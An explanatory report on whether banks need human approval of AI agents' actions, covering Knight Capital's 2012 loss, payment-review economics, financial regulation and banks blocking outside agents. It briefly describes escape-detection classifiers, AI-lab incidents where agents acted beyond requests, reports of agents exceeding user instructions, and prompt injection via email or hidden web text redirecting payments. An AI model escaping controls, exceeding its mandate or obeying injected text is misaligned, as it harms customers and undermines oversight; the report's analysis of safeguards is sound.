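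Both companies have since moved some of their checks earlier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories, used to detect attempts to escape a test environment. The classifier blocks such an action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This works much like a checkpoint with software as the first reviewer. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This pause still comes after the agent has started to act, so it limits the damage but can't always prevent it.

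### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Software was causing losses faster than people could respond long before language-model agents existed. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million because of a faulty software update. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued after an investigation, explains what went wrong.

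Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had once counted the shares already bought and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program without retesting the old function. The setting that turned on the new code also turned on the old function.

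When the market opened at 9:30, the seven updated servers worked properly. The eighth started the old function, which no longer stopped when it should. It turned 212 customer orders into millions, which led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own.

People could have intervened at several points. From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the router, but they weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Senior employees saw an enormous position building up after the market opened. Their monitoring tool showed only completed trades, didn't display the limits these employees were supposed to enforce, and fell behind when volumes were high. The account where the shares accumulated had a $2 million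 limit, but exceeding it didn't stop any orders.

Knight's staff then made the problem worse. They guessed that the new code was at fault and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function on those servers too. The router kept trading while they looked for the cause. Knight was losing an average of over $10 million a minute, so they had little time to try another fix.

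Knight had what would now be called humans on the loop. They could see that something was wrong, but they did not clearly understand the problem and had no rule for when to disconnect the system. The loss is strong evidence against relying on people to watch a fast system and correct its errors afterwards.

No employee could have approved each order, because Knight's router sent more than a thousand a second. The SEC faulted Knight for lacking automatic controls immediately before orders reached the market, such as a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. It also concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event, but Knight had no rule requiring a second technician to do one.

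Installing the code took several days and nobody was in a hurry, so that was a much better time for a person to approve it. If a double-check had cost $100 and had an 80% chance of finding the missed server, it would have been worthwhile even if the risk of such a disaster was only one in 3.6 million. Banks can apply the same principle to agents. Changing an agent's model, instructions or permissions affects every later payment, so a person should approve the change even where individual payments don't need approval.

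The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, a small sum next to its trading loss, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC also found that Knight had reacted too narrowly to earlier mistakes. In October 2011 it had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market. Knight fixed that problem afterwards but didn't consider whether other systems could send wrong orders too, so the broader weakness remained.

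### What waiting costs

The obvious objection to all this is that approval causes losses of its own. A payment that waits for a person can arrive late, and an approver can refuse a good payment by mistake, as BNY's reviewers did when they sent back some of their agent's correct work. The break-even rule can include these costs if the bank adds them to the price of a review:

error rate × catch rate × loss > cost of review + average cost of delay and wrong refusals

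Wrongful refusals usually change the threshold little. If approvers wrongly refuse one payment in 100, and each mistake costs £50 to sort out, the average cost of a review rises by 50p, which raises the threshold from £5,000 to about £5,600.

Reviewing a payment before it is made can do more harm than good when there is a deadline. Some suppliers offer a 2% discount for payment within ten days, which is worth £730 on a £36,500 invoice. Reviewing that payment costs £4 and prevents an average loss of about £29, a net gain of about £25. If waiting for approval made the client miss the discount more than about 3% of the time, the lost discounts would outweigh that gain. The bank would do better to review urgent payments first, or to have the agent prepare them a day earlier, than to abandon the check.

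Manual work also produces errors, and Knight's disaster started with one. If clerks get 0.5% of payments wrong and an agent gets 0.1% wrong, a bank that keeps the clerks because it doesn't fully trust the agent leaves its approvers five times as many mistakes to find. This is a good argument for letting the agent prepare payments but a weaker one for letting it release them, because the bank can keep the approver's check and still get the agent's lower error rate.

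The objection is strongest for urgent actions that prevent harm, such as freezing a stolen card or disconnecting a faulty router. Stopping payments briefly is also usually cheap. Holding the day's £6.2 million for an hour would cost about £85 in interest, even at 12% a year. A bank can therefore require approval to release a large payment and still let any employee, or the software itself, stop the agent without approval.

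## What do law and financial supervisors require?

Financial rules rarely require a person to approve each action an AI agent takes. More often they require a firm to oversee its systems effectively and make somebody answerable for them. Some rules do require a person to approve particular decisions, such as accepting a politician as a private-banking client, but none of those rules covers an ordinary payment to a supplier.

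These rules differ in force. A firm that breaks the law can face a fine or a lawsuit. A supervisory expectation describes how a regulator thinks firms should manage a risk. Failing to meet one is not an offence in itself, but the regulator can hold it against the firm in an inspection and demand changes. A firm can ignore voluntary guidance, such as IMDA's framework or SAFR, without penalty.

| Rule | Force | Must a person approve single actions? |
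|---|---|---|
| Singapore: MAS guidelines on AI risk | Supervisory expectation, from October 2027 | No general requirement |
| Singapore: anti-money-laundering notice for banks | Binding | Yes, before a bank accepts certain high-risk clients |
| US: FINRA's 2026 oversight report | Guidance on existing rules | No, but firms should consider where they need a person |
| US: FINRA's rule on communications | Binding | Yes, for most material sent to more than 25 retail investors |
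| US: SEC's market access rule | Binding | No, software checks each order |
| US: banking agencies' guidance on model risk | Supervisory guidance | No, and it leaves out agents |
| US: duty to explain credit refusals | Binding | No |
| EU: AI Act's article on human oversight | Binding, from December 2027 for credit scoring | No, except for some biometric identification |
| EU: data-protection rule on automated decisions | Binding | Sometimes, if the decision seriously affects an individual |
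| UK: senior managers regime | Binding | No, but a named manager answers for each area |
| International: FSB's sound practices | Voluntary | Firms should set their own triggers for approval |

### Singapore

MAS issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the main expectations. Firms should make clear who is accountable for AI risks, manage those risks throughout a system's life, control the AI they get from other companies, and match their effort to the risk.

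Tan (2026) reported in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* that Sections 3 and 4, which cover oversight and systems for managing risk, apply from 7 October 2027. Firms have until 7 October 2028 to meet Sections 5 and 6, which cover controls over a system's life cycle. Fintech News Singapore reported that the November 2025 consultation draft included human oversight among the life-cycle controls, so banks probably have until 2028 to meet that expectation.

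The draft asked for more than a person's presence. Lexplosion Solutions' *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* (2026) explains that human oversight should account for decision fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output too readily. Firms should also document when people intervene. A bank that had one employee approve all 1,000 of the day's supplier payments, at about 29 seconds each, would have a human in the loop for every payment but could still fall short of the draft's expectations.

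Under the draft, a firm rates each AI system by its possible impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, notes that the rating takes account of how much autonomy the system has been given and how much human oversight it has. A payments agent that releases money on its own would tend to get a higher rating than one that only prepares payments, and a higher rating brings stricter controls. The draft therefore gives banks a reason to keep an approval step but does not require one.

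ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for banks and other financial firms in Asia, objected that the draft named AI agents but still appeared to rest on assumptions from traditional machine learning. It also asked whether a firm must list several agents separately in its inventory if they run on one underlying system. For Bank of Singapore's source-of-wealth tool, a single entry would show the risk of the whole process, whereas separate entries would show what each agent can do. ASIFMA's members would have to maintain a longer inventory, but the question is fair because an agent's permissions matter as much as the system it belongs to.

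MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance it needs for agentic AI. *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (Tan, 2026) reported a similar position from the Singapore government as a whole. MAS has not committed to making SAFR mandatory, according to Fintech News Singapore.

Under MAS's final guidelines, a financial institution is accountable for the AI used in its services, even if another company developed or operates it (CNA, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*, 2026). If a bank buys a payments agent that pays the wrong account, the bank may have a claim against the vendor, but it still has to answer to MAS.

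MAS Notice 626, an older and stricter rule that legally binds banks, covers some of the work agents now do. It requires senior management to approve a relationship with a politically exposed person (someone with a prominent public role) or that person's close relative or associate. The bank must also establish the source of the client's wealth. The same measures apply to other clients that the bank considers high-risk. For all these clients, the final sign-off on Bank of Singapore's agent-written reports is a legal duty, however accurate the agents are. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, recommends similar approval, so many other countries have comparable rules.

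### United States

FINRA's 2026 oversight report, which it published in December 2025, contains the most specific list of agent risks from a US financial regulator:

- Autonomy: an agent may act without a person validating and approving the action.
- Scope and authority: it may go beyond what the user intended or was allowed to delegate.
- Auditability: its reasoning over many steps can be hard to trace or explain.
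- Data sensitivity: it may store, disclose or misuse confidential information.
- Domain knowledge: a general-purpose agent may not know enough about the industry to do complex tasks reliably.
- Rewards: a badly designed reward may lead it to make decisions that harm investors, firms or markets.

FINRA adds that the familiar problems of generative AI, such as bias and hallucination, apply to agents too.

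A checkpoint removes the first risk for the actions it covers and reduces the second, since an approver can refuse a payment that exceeds the agent's authority. It does much less to protect data. An employee who approves a £4,800 payment for office chairs would not see that the agent had also copied the client's whole supplier list to an outside service. An approver may also approve an error in an unfamiliar area because they lack the knowledge to notice it.

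The report suggests that firms consider where to place a human in the loop and how to track and restrict what agents do, but it creates no new obligations. The binding rule behind these suggestions is FINRA Rule 3110, which requires a broker to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law. FINRA applies this rule whatever technology a firm uses, so a firm that lets an agent act alone has to show that its supervision still works.

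Some of FINRA's other rules require a person's agreement in advance. Under Rule 2210, a qualified supervisor must approve most written material before a firm sends it to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. An agent can draft a newsletter for 500 clients, but it can't send it without that approval. A reply to one client usually counts as correspondence, which the firm must supervise but doesn't have to approve message by message. Most conversations with Morgan Stanley's planned client assistants would probably count as correspondence too. A broker also needs the customer's consent to each trade unless the customer has given it written authority to trade at its own discretion.

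For stock-market orders, by contrast, the SEC's 2010 market access rule, which it later found Knight Capital had violated, requires brokers to have automatic controls that block orders that exceed preset financial limits or look like errors. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. Software therefore checks every order before it takes effect, and a person is accountable for the software. The rule is probably the closest existing legal model for an agent that makes payments within fixed limits.

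Banks have less specific guidance. Under guidance issued in 2011, US bank supervisors expected banks to have their models independently tested, monitor them and set clear limits on their use. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance in April 2026. The new version excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies describe as novel and rapidly evolving. It can still cover a fraud model that an agent consults, but not the agent that decides what to do with the model's score.

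Despite the exclusion, banks' general duty to operate safely and soundly still applies to their use of agents. But the exclusion leaves them without a detailed account of what examiners will consider adequate. A cautious bank might reasonably apply the older testing and monitoring practices to its agents anyway.

US lending law also constrains agents. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses a loan must generally notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The notice must give specific reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant of the right to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't specific enough.

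This is awkward for a lender whose agent uses a language model to decide. Suppose the agent refuses a $20,000 loan and then writes that the applicant's income was too low. That explanation may be plausible without describing what produced the refusal. Adding a human approver doesn't solve this problem, because an employee can agree to the refusal without knowing why the agent proposed it. A lender would be safer if a model with traceable factors made the assessment and the agent only collected the documents.

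### European Union

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Another article requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with enough training and authority.

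These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments known as the digital omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses on the same list.

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each credit decision. Its final paragraph does impose such a requirement on remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, which is known as a four-eyes rule. The legislators therefore considered such a requirement, and its absence for credit scoring is good evidence that they meant oversight of lending systems to take other forms as well.

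The EU AI Act's high-risk list does not include agents that pay suppliers. It also leaves out agents that assess loans to companies, because the entry on creditworthiness covers only natural persons. A European bank could therefore comply with Article 14 without putting a human checkpoint anywhere in its corporate payments.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) goes further for individuals, and it already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A lender may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the lender relies on the contract or on consent, the person can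 still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

Article 22 therefore requires a lender to have a person take part in each decision unless an exception applies. If one does, the lender's system can refuse loans alone, as long as somebody reviews the refusals that applicants challenge. If the system refuses 400 applicants a day and 5% of them object, the reviewer has 20 cases a day instead of 400.

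The Court of Justice of the European Union made the rule harder to avoid in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that it just supplied scores and the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the law would have had a gap, because the lender would not know how the agency had calculated the score and the agency would have no duty to explain it.

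The same reasoning matters for a bank that has an employee review an agent's recommendations. Suppose an agent recommends refusing 400 applicants in a day, and one employee reviews them all in eight hours, about 72 seconds each. If the employee almost never disagrees, the agent's recommendation has decided the outcome. European data protection authorities had already advised that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision. So formally having a human in the loop doesn't settle whether a decision is "solely" automated.

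In February 2025 the court added a duty to explain automated decisions. A phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. Like the American rule, this duty limits which systems a lender can use, whoever makes the final decision.

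### United Kingdom

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, has declined to write rules specifically for AI. It relies on existing ones, chiefly the senior managers regime and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. In January 2026 it commissioned Sheldon Mills to review how AI, including more autonomous agents, could change retail financial services. That month, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for waiting to see what would happen, and asked the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how much senior managers need to know about the AI they are responsible for.

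The committee's request addressed the weakest point in the FCA's approach. Under the senior managers regime, each senior manager at a bank has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can take action against the manager personally, but it has to show that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Nobody yet knows quite what those steps are for an AI agent. They could include testing, spending limits and an off-switch, or approval of every large payment.

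A case from before the spread of AI agents gives some idea of what supervisors require. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and left many of them unable to use their accounts. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. The following year the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' safety, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB properly managed the supplier responsible for the move, including by checking whether the supplier was ready.

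The regulator held Abarca responsible for how he had overseen the supplier, not for failing to approve each customer's login or payment. A manager in charge of an agent could similarly be at fault for relying on a vendor's assurances without testing them, whether or not employees approved individual payments.

The UK has also moved away from the EU on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make more decisions without human involvement, provided people can contest the outcome and obtain human intervention. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A UK lender therefore has more freedom than a German one to let a system refuse loans, although its managers are just as answerable for the results.

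### The Financial Stability Board's advice

The FSB has come closest to recommending checkpoints for agents. In June 2026 it proposed 12 practices for consultation, including human oversight, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on 'sound' AI practices for financial institutions* (2026). It also "strongly" encouraged boards to consider safeguards against the risks of AI, including agentic AI, Reuters reported in *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). But the FSB doesn't intend the practices as an international standard or a prescriptive approach, according to one of its presentations.

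The limits of human review at scale shaped the FSB's advice on oversight, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. This helps explain why, in October, the FSB called for risk-based triggers for human approval rather than approval of everything. A bank could comply by having an employee approve changed account numbers and payments above £20,000. The FSB lets each bank set the threshold, since the bank knows its own error rates and losses.

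### Does accountability require a person at each action?

A common argument for human approval is that nobody can punish an agent, so a person or company must be responsible for what it does. An agent has no money to pay a fine, no licence to lose and no career to protect, so a penalty can neither deter it nor make it compensate whoever it harmed.

A company can be held responsible for its chatbot's answer even if no employee approved it, as Air Canada was in 2024. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812 to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

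The argument that accountability requires a person to approve each action also depends on the premise that people can fairly answer only for what they control. That premise is reasonable, but approving each action is only one kind of control. A manager who owns a payments agent can choose its tools, cap its daily spending, decide when to update its model and switch it off. If the agent pays out £15,000 on a forgery because the manager set no rule for changed account numbers, the manager can answer for that omission without having seen the payment.

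Ravi Menon, the former head of MAS, has asked why a bank would give an AI agent looser boundaries than it gives a seasoned portfolio manager, as Tan (2026) reported in *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*. The comparison supports firm limits more than approval of each action, because a portfolio manager trades within a mandate without asking the client about every trade. But clients allow this partly because the manager can be dismissed or banned from the industry. An agent has no such reason to be careful, so its limits should probably be tighter than a person's.

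Ownership can fail as a basis for accountability if the owner cannot predict what the agent will do. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004, arguing that the maker or operator of a machine that learns may no longer have enough control over it to deserve blame. The agents in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents did things nobody had asked for, which makes the worry more concrete, but the companies did control whether those agents could reach the internet. Owners who cannot predict an agent's behaviour can still limit what it is able to do, and they should not put it into service if they cannot do that either.

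Approval also creates an accountability problem. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish has called the person nearest to an automated system a "moral crumple zone", because that person can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. An employee with 29 seconds for each payment is in that position. The log would show the employee's name beside a payment to a fraudster, even though the manager who set the workload decided how much checking the payment got. A bank that relies on approvals for accountability therefore needs to hold that manager responsible too.

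JPMorgan Chase wants each material action to have an identifiable owner, but the owner does not have to approve the action in advance. For example, a treasurer could own all the transfers an agent makes between a company's accounts, review them weekly and answer for any that go wrong.

Accountability therefore requires every agent to have an owner, but it requires a person to approve each action only in some cases. The best candidates are decisions that need judgement and can't be reduced to limits set in advance, such as whether to accept a politically exposed client whose fortune has an unusual history. For ordinary payments, a stronger reason than accountability for requiring approval is that it can stop a loss the bank could not recover.

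### Where banks go further than the rules

Most approval steps that banks have described go beyond what AI rules require. No rule in the table requires a BNY employee to review each corrected address on a cross-border payment. The law also generally doesn't require a UBS adviser to approve each trade if the client has consented to it or granted a discretionary mandate.

The general rules on internal control, which are much older than AI agents, come closer to requiring what banks do. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, expects banks to separate conflicting duties. It warns that assigning such duties to one person or team "without dual controls or other countermeasures" may help them conceal losses and errors. Banks usually meet this expectation for payments through maker-checker. "Other countermeasures" could include software, but a bank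 that removed the human checker would have to persuade its supervisor that the replacement worked at least as well.

Uncertainty about what supervisors would accept in place of human approval gives banks another reason to keep it. After something goes wrong, a regulator judges whether the manager took reasonable steps, and by then a missing precaution is easy to see. The manager can easily produce an approval record, but would find it harder to explain statistics showing that the agent makes fewer mistakes than clerks, particularly to the client who lost £36,500. Until supervisors say what they would accept, a manager who removes approval takes a personal risk for a saving that goes mostly to the bank.

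This incentive can produce checkpoints that protect the bank's managers better than its clients. If the purpose is to record an employee's name in the log, it hardly matters whether that employee had time to read the invoice. In its draft, MAS discourages such checkpoints by asking firms to plan for fatigue and record interventions. The European view that token involvement doesn't count also discourages them. To satisfy either, a bank would have to know how often its approvers refuse a payment and how often they are right.

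## Why do banks restrict AI agents that act for their customers?

A bank chooses and tests its own agents and decides what they can access. It has no such control over an agent that a customer picks, such as an assistant app that pays bills or looks for a better savings rate. The easiest way for a customer to give such an agent access to an account is to share the username and password. In October 2026, several large US banks said they were restricting or blocking outside agents. They cited security and unclear liability, but they had also told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits elsewhere.

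### The October 2026 restrictions

On an earnings call on 13 October, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let just any outside agent into its systems. Its chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, said it blocked some services that let agents move money with a customer's shared credentials, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Within a week, Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab had also said that outside agents could not move customers' money. Schwab was blocking Muse, an assistant that Meta launched in September, dozens of times a week, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

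On 22 October, Axios published a more alarming account, *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts* (Mills, 2026). Its unnamed sources said that large US banks had detected outside agents inside customer accounts. Some agents had contacted the banks' call centres, and some seemed to attempt things their users had not asked for. The sources also said that Morgan Stanley had begun to block outside agents, and that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them.

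The report calls these agents unauthorised, which generally means that the bank had not agreed to their access. Customers had usually given the agents permission and a password, which most banks' rules forbid. The claim that some agents went beyond their instructions is harder to assess, because a bank cannot see what a customer told an agent in another company's app. According to EconoTimes, a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", and Reuters said it could not immediately verify the report. Morgan Stanley could still have blocked agents as a precaution.

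Axios did not report how many agents were involved or describe any customer's loss, so its account is weak evidence that agents are misbehaving in bank accounts. Agents have, however, exceeded their instructions in AI companies' own tests. There is much stronger evidence that customers share their passwords with agents, because the banks themselves describe blocking the practice.

### What a shared password doesn't show

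Banks built their fraud and identity checks for people, not for agents using a customer's own credentials, as panellists warned in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. A correct password shows only that whoever is logging in knows it. If a customer asks an agent to move $500 into savings and the agent sends $5,000 to the customer's landlord by mistake, the bank sees a valid login and a familiar payee but has no record of the original request.

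Sending a one-time code to the customer's phone doesn't solve this, because the customer can pass the code to the agent. The bank might recognise software by its speed or its connection from a data centre, but an agent working in the browser on the customer's laptop looks much like the customer. One bank executive told Mills that it was hard to tell agents apart, and to know whether a user had authorised an agent or the agent had got into the account on its own.

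A password also lets the agent do far more than most tasks need. An agent that only has to check whether a salary has arrived could also add a payee, change the postal address or apply for a loan. If the agent also reads the customer's email, an attacker could use a prompt injection in one message to make it do any of these things. The customer has to change the password to withdraw the agent's access.

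### Read-only access

Most banks already allow agents read-only access or are moving towards it, according to Mills. Citi said in a statement that its customers can authorise it through "certain Citi-approved open banking providers" (quoted in Sunil, 2026, *US banks block AI agents amid fears of unauthorized access*). Budgeting services such as Quicken already have such access. Typically, the customer logs in on the bank's own page and chooses which accounts to share. The bank then issues the app a token, a string of characters that lets it read those accounts and do nothing else. The customer can cancel the token without changing the password.

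An agent with read-only access can warn of an overdraft or find a subscription the customer has forgotten. It can also point out that $10,000 in an account paying 0.1% would earn $390 more a year at 4%. But it can't move the money, so the customer has to log in and transfer it. Read-only access rules out most of what makes an agent different from a budgeting app, including paying bills as they arrive.

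Read-only access protects the customer's money better than their data. Quick and colleagues report a concern that agents with memory could reuse sensitive financial information in contexts the customer never agreed to, and a prompt injection could still expose the account history. The restriction also covers only the bank's own platform, so an agent that has the customer's credit card number can spend money without logging in to the bank.

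### Who pays for an agent's mistake?

The US Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rule, Regulation E, limit what consumers lose when a thief takes money from their account. A customer who reports an unauthorised transfer within two days of discovering it loses at most $50, according to *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks. One who reports it later but within 60 days loses at most $500. If the bank and the customer disagree about whether the customer authorised a transfer, the bank has to prove that the customer did.

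Sharing a password can remove that protection. According to the text of Regulation E on eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, a transfer does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave the "access device" to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person was no longer authorised to make transfers. Access devices include cards, PINs and "other means that may be used by a consumer" to start a transfer, according to the official commentary in CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*. An online banking password almost certainly qualifies. So a customer who would lose $50 if a thief made the transfer could lose the whole $5,000 if their own agent made it, and would have to try to recover the money from the landlord or the agent's provider.

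The law firm Goodwin regards the question of whether an agent's transfers count as authorised as largely settled. Its *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that the law presumes a transfer to be authorised even if the agent did something the consumer never intended. The Consumer Bankers Association is less certain, and asks whether a customer who authorises an AI agent has "provided" an access device, and what happens if an attacker takes control of the agent.

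Goodwin's reading seems right when an agent run by a company makes an ordinary mistake, because the customer gave the password to that company. It is more doubtful when an attacker is involved, because the customer never meant to give the attacker access, and Regulation E does protect people whose credentials a thief obtains by fraud. The reading is also harder to apply to an agent that runs entirely on the customer's computer, because the rule refers to a "person" and there may be no person involved other than the customer.

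Credit cards give consumers more grounds to dispute a payment. A payment counts as authorised if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority, but the cardholder can still dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. The merchant usually bears the loss, so merchants have their own reason to block agents. Businesses have less protection than consumers. Goodwin explains that if a bank and its business client have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the client even if nobody authorised it.

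UK law has a similar effect through different rules. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must normally refund a payment that the customer did not consent to, and the customer bears at most £35 of a loss from stolen credentials. But the customer can bear the whole loss if they broke their duty to keep those credentials safe, either intentionally or through gross negligence. Giving a password to an agent against the bank's terms could well count as such a breach, though the bank would have to prove it.

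UK customers have an alternative to sharing a password. The regulations require banks to accept payment requests from authorised payment initiation firms, and the customer approves the payment with the bank. The bank refunds the customer for any unauthorised payment made this way and can claim the money from the firm if the firm was at fault. An agent's provider could become an authorised firm or work through one.

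US banks worry about the loss even though their customers usually bear it. Quick and colleagues found that banks often have to manage the dispute and absorb the initial cost, and that customers and regulators sometimes expect them to pay even when no rule requires it. A customer who has lost $5,000 is also likely to call the bank before calling the maker of a free app. Bank of America is working on protocols to settle who is liable for payments that an AI authorises, and has restricted agents' access to consumer deposits in the meantime.

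### Signed mandates and agent credentials

A safer system would give each agent its own credentials and attach a record of what the customer allowed. Andrew Shikiar, chief executive of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for passwordless login, says banks are right to limit or block agents until they can verify both. Daly (2026) reports in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* that the alliance is working with other standards organisations on digital versions of documents such as passports and driving licences. An agent could then show that a verified person had authorised it to do particular things within set limits.

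A mandate is a record of what the customer has allowed the agent to do. The customer's phone digitally signs the mandate with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key signed exactly this text. If an agent or an attacker changes a $500 limit to $5,000, the signature no longer matches. The agent signs its own messages with a different key, so a bank can tell the agent from the customer.

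Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, applies this method to purchases. One of the Consumer Bankers Association's examples of an agent's task is to find and buy the best laptop under $500 for a 13-year-old. In outline, the purchase would go like this:

1. The agent turns the request into an "intent mandate" for one refundable laptop, costing under $500 with delivery, by Friday. The customer reads it and signs it on their phone.
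2. The agent finds a laptop for $460 and presents the mandate to the shop. The shop signs a "cart" that fixes the model, the price and the terms of sale.
3. The agent requests payment. A "payment mandate" tells the card network and the bank that issued the card that an agent is buying and the customer is not present.
4. The bank approves the payment, refuses it or asks the customer to confirm.
5. The shop ships the laptop, and the signed records remain available in case of a dispute.

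If the agent chose a $540 laptop, the purchase would fail a check against the mandate. If hidden text on a web page led the agent to buy a $460 gift card, that purchase would also fail, as long as someone other than the agent does the check.

When the customer is present, they sign the finished cart, which puts a human in the loop. An intent mandate signed days earlier lets the agent act on its own within limits. It is unclear whether such a mandate would satisfy Bank of America, which wants a person to approve money leaving an account.

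Mandates also can't settle disputes about things the customer never thought to mention. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a flight matching every instruction but leaves one hour to change planes, clear customs and recheck bags. The signed record would show what the customer asked for, but not whether the request included a connection the customer could actually make. Goodwin therefore recommends that agents pause for confirmation when a merchant or an amount is unusual.

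Payment networks have started to build parts of this system. Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce its limits and keep records. Its Trusted Agent Protocol lets an approved agent sign its requests to a shop's website, so the shop can tell it from other bots. According to FS Vector's *Agentic Payments*, Meta and an industry coalition have proposed defining an agent's authority with intent mandates and tokenised credentials, which replace the real account details. Meta has an interest in a solution because Schwab is turning away Meta's assistant.

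Proving who signed a mandate may be the slower part in the US, which leaves digital identity to the states. Several states offer driving licences on a phone, but Shikiar told Daly that most people don't know what to do with them. The EU has told its members to offer every citizen a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026 and expects banks to accept it by 2027, though the European Commission doubts that every country will be on time.

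### The case against the restrictions

Customers can already let an accountant or a relative handle their money, and many would like an agent to do the same. An agent could be especially useful to people who find financial decisions hard. Quick and colleagues report that in laboratory tests by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, a tool that helped people divide repayments among several debts most benefited those with the least financial knowledge. The tool gave recommendations that people could override, so the tests are stronger evidence for letting agents advise customers than for giving agents customers' passwords.

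Banks also profit when customers leave their money where it is. The average US checking account pays 0.1%, while an agent could automatically move spare cash to accounts paying 3.3% to 5%, according to a report by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Albu writes that paying 3% on those deposits would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings.

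Some of the firms that restrict outside agents are building competing tools. JPMorgan Chase is developing a service called Smart Cash that would move customers' idle money, and Schwab is introducing an assistant called Charley, according to PYMNTS. A customer who can use only the bank's own agent may not learn about a better rate at another bank.

Outside agents can have conflicts of interest too. An app that earns a commission from a savings provider might move a customer's money there even when another account pays more. People at the Consumer Bankers Association's 2025 symposium suggested that hiding the commission could count as deception under US consumer law. This is a reason to make all agents, including a bank's own, disclose who pays them.

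Banks also argue that agents could make deposits less stable. If thousands of agents reacted to the same rumour about a bank, they could withdraw its deposits faster than people would. Banks use cheap deposits to fund loans, so higher rates for savers could also make borrowing more expensive. Regulators should take both effects seriously, and Albu reports that they have privately welcomed the restrictions. But neither effect has to do with protecting customers from faulty agents.

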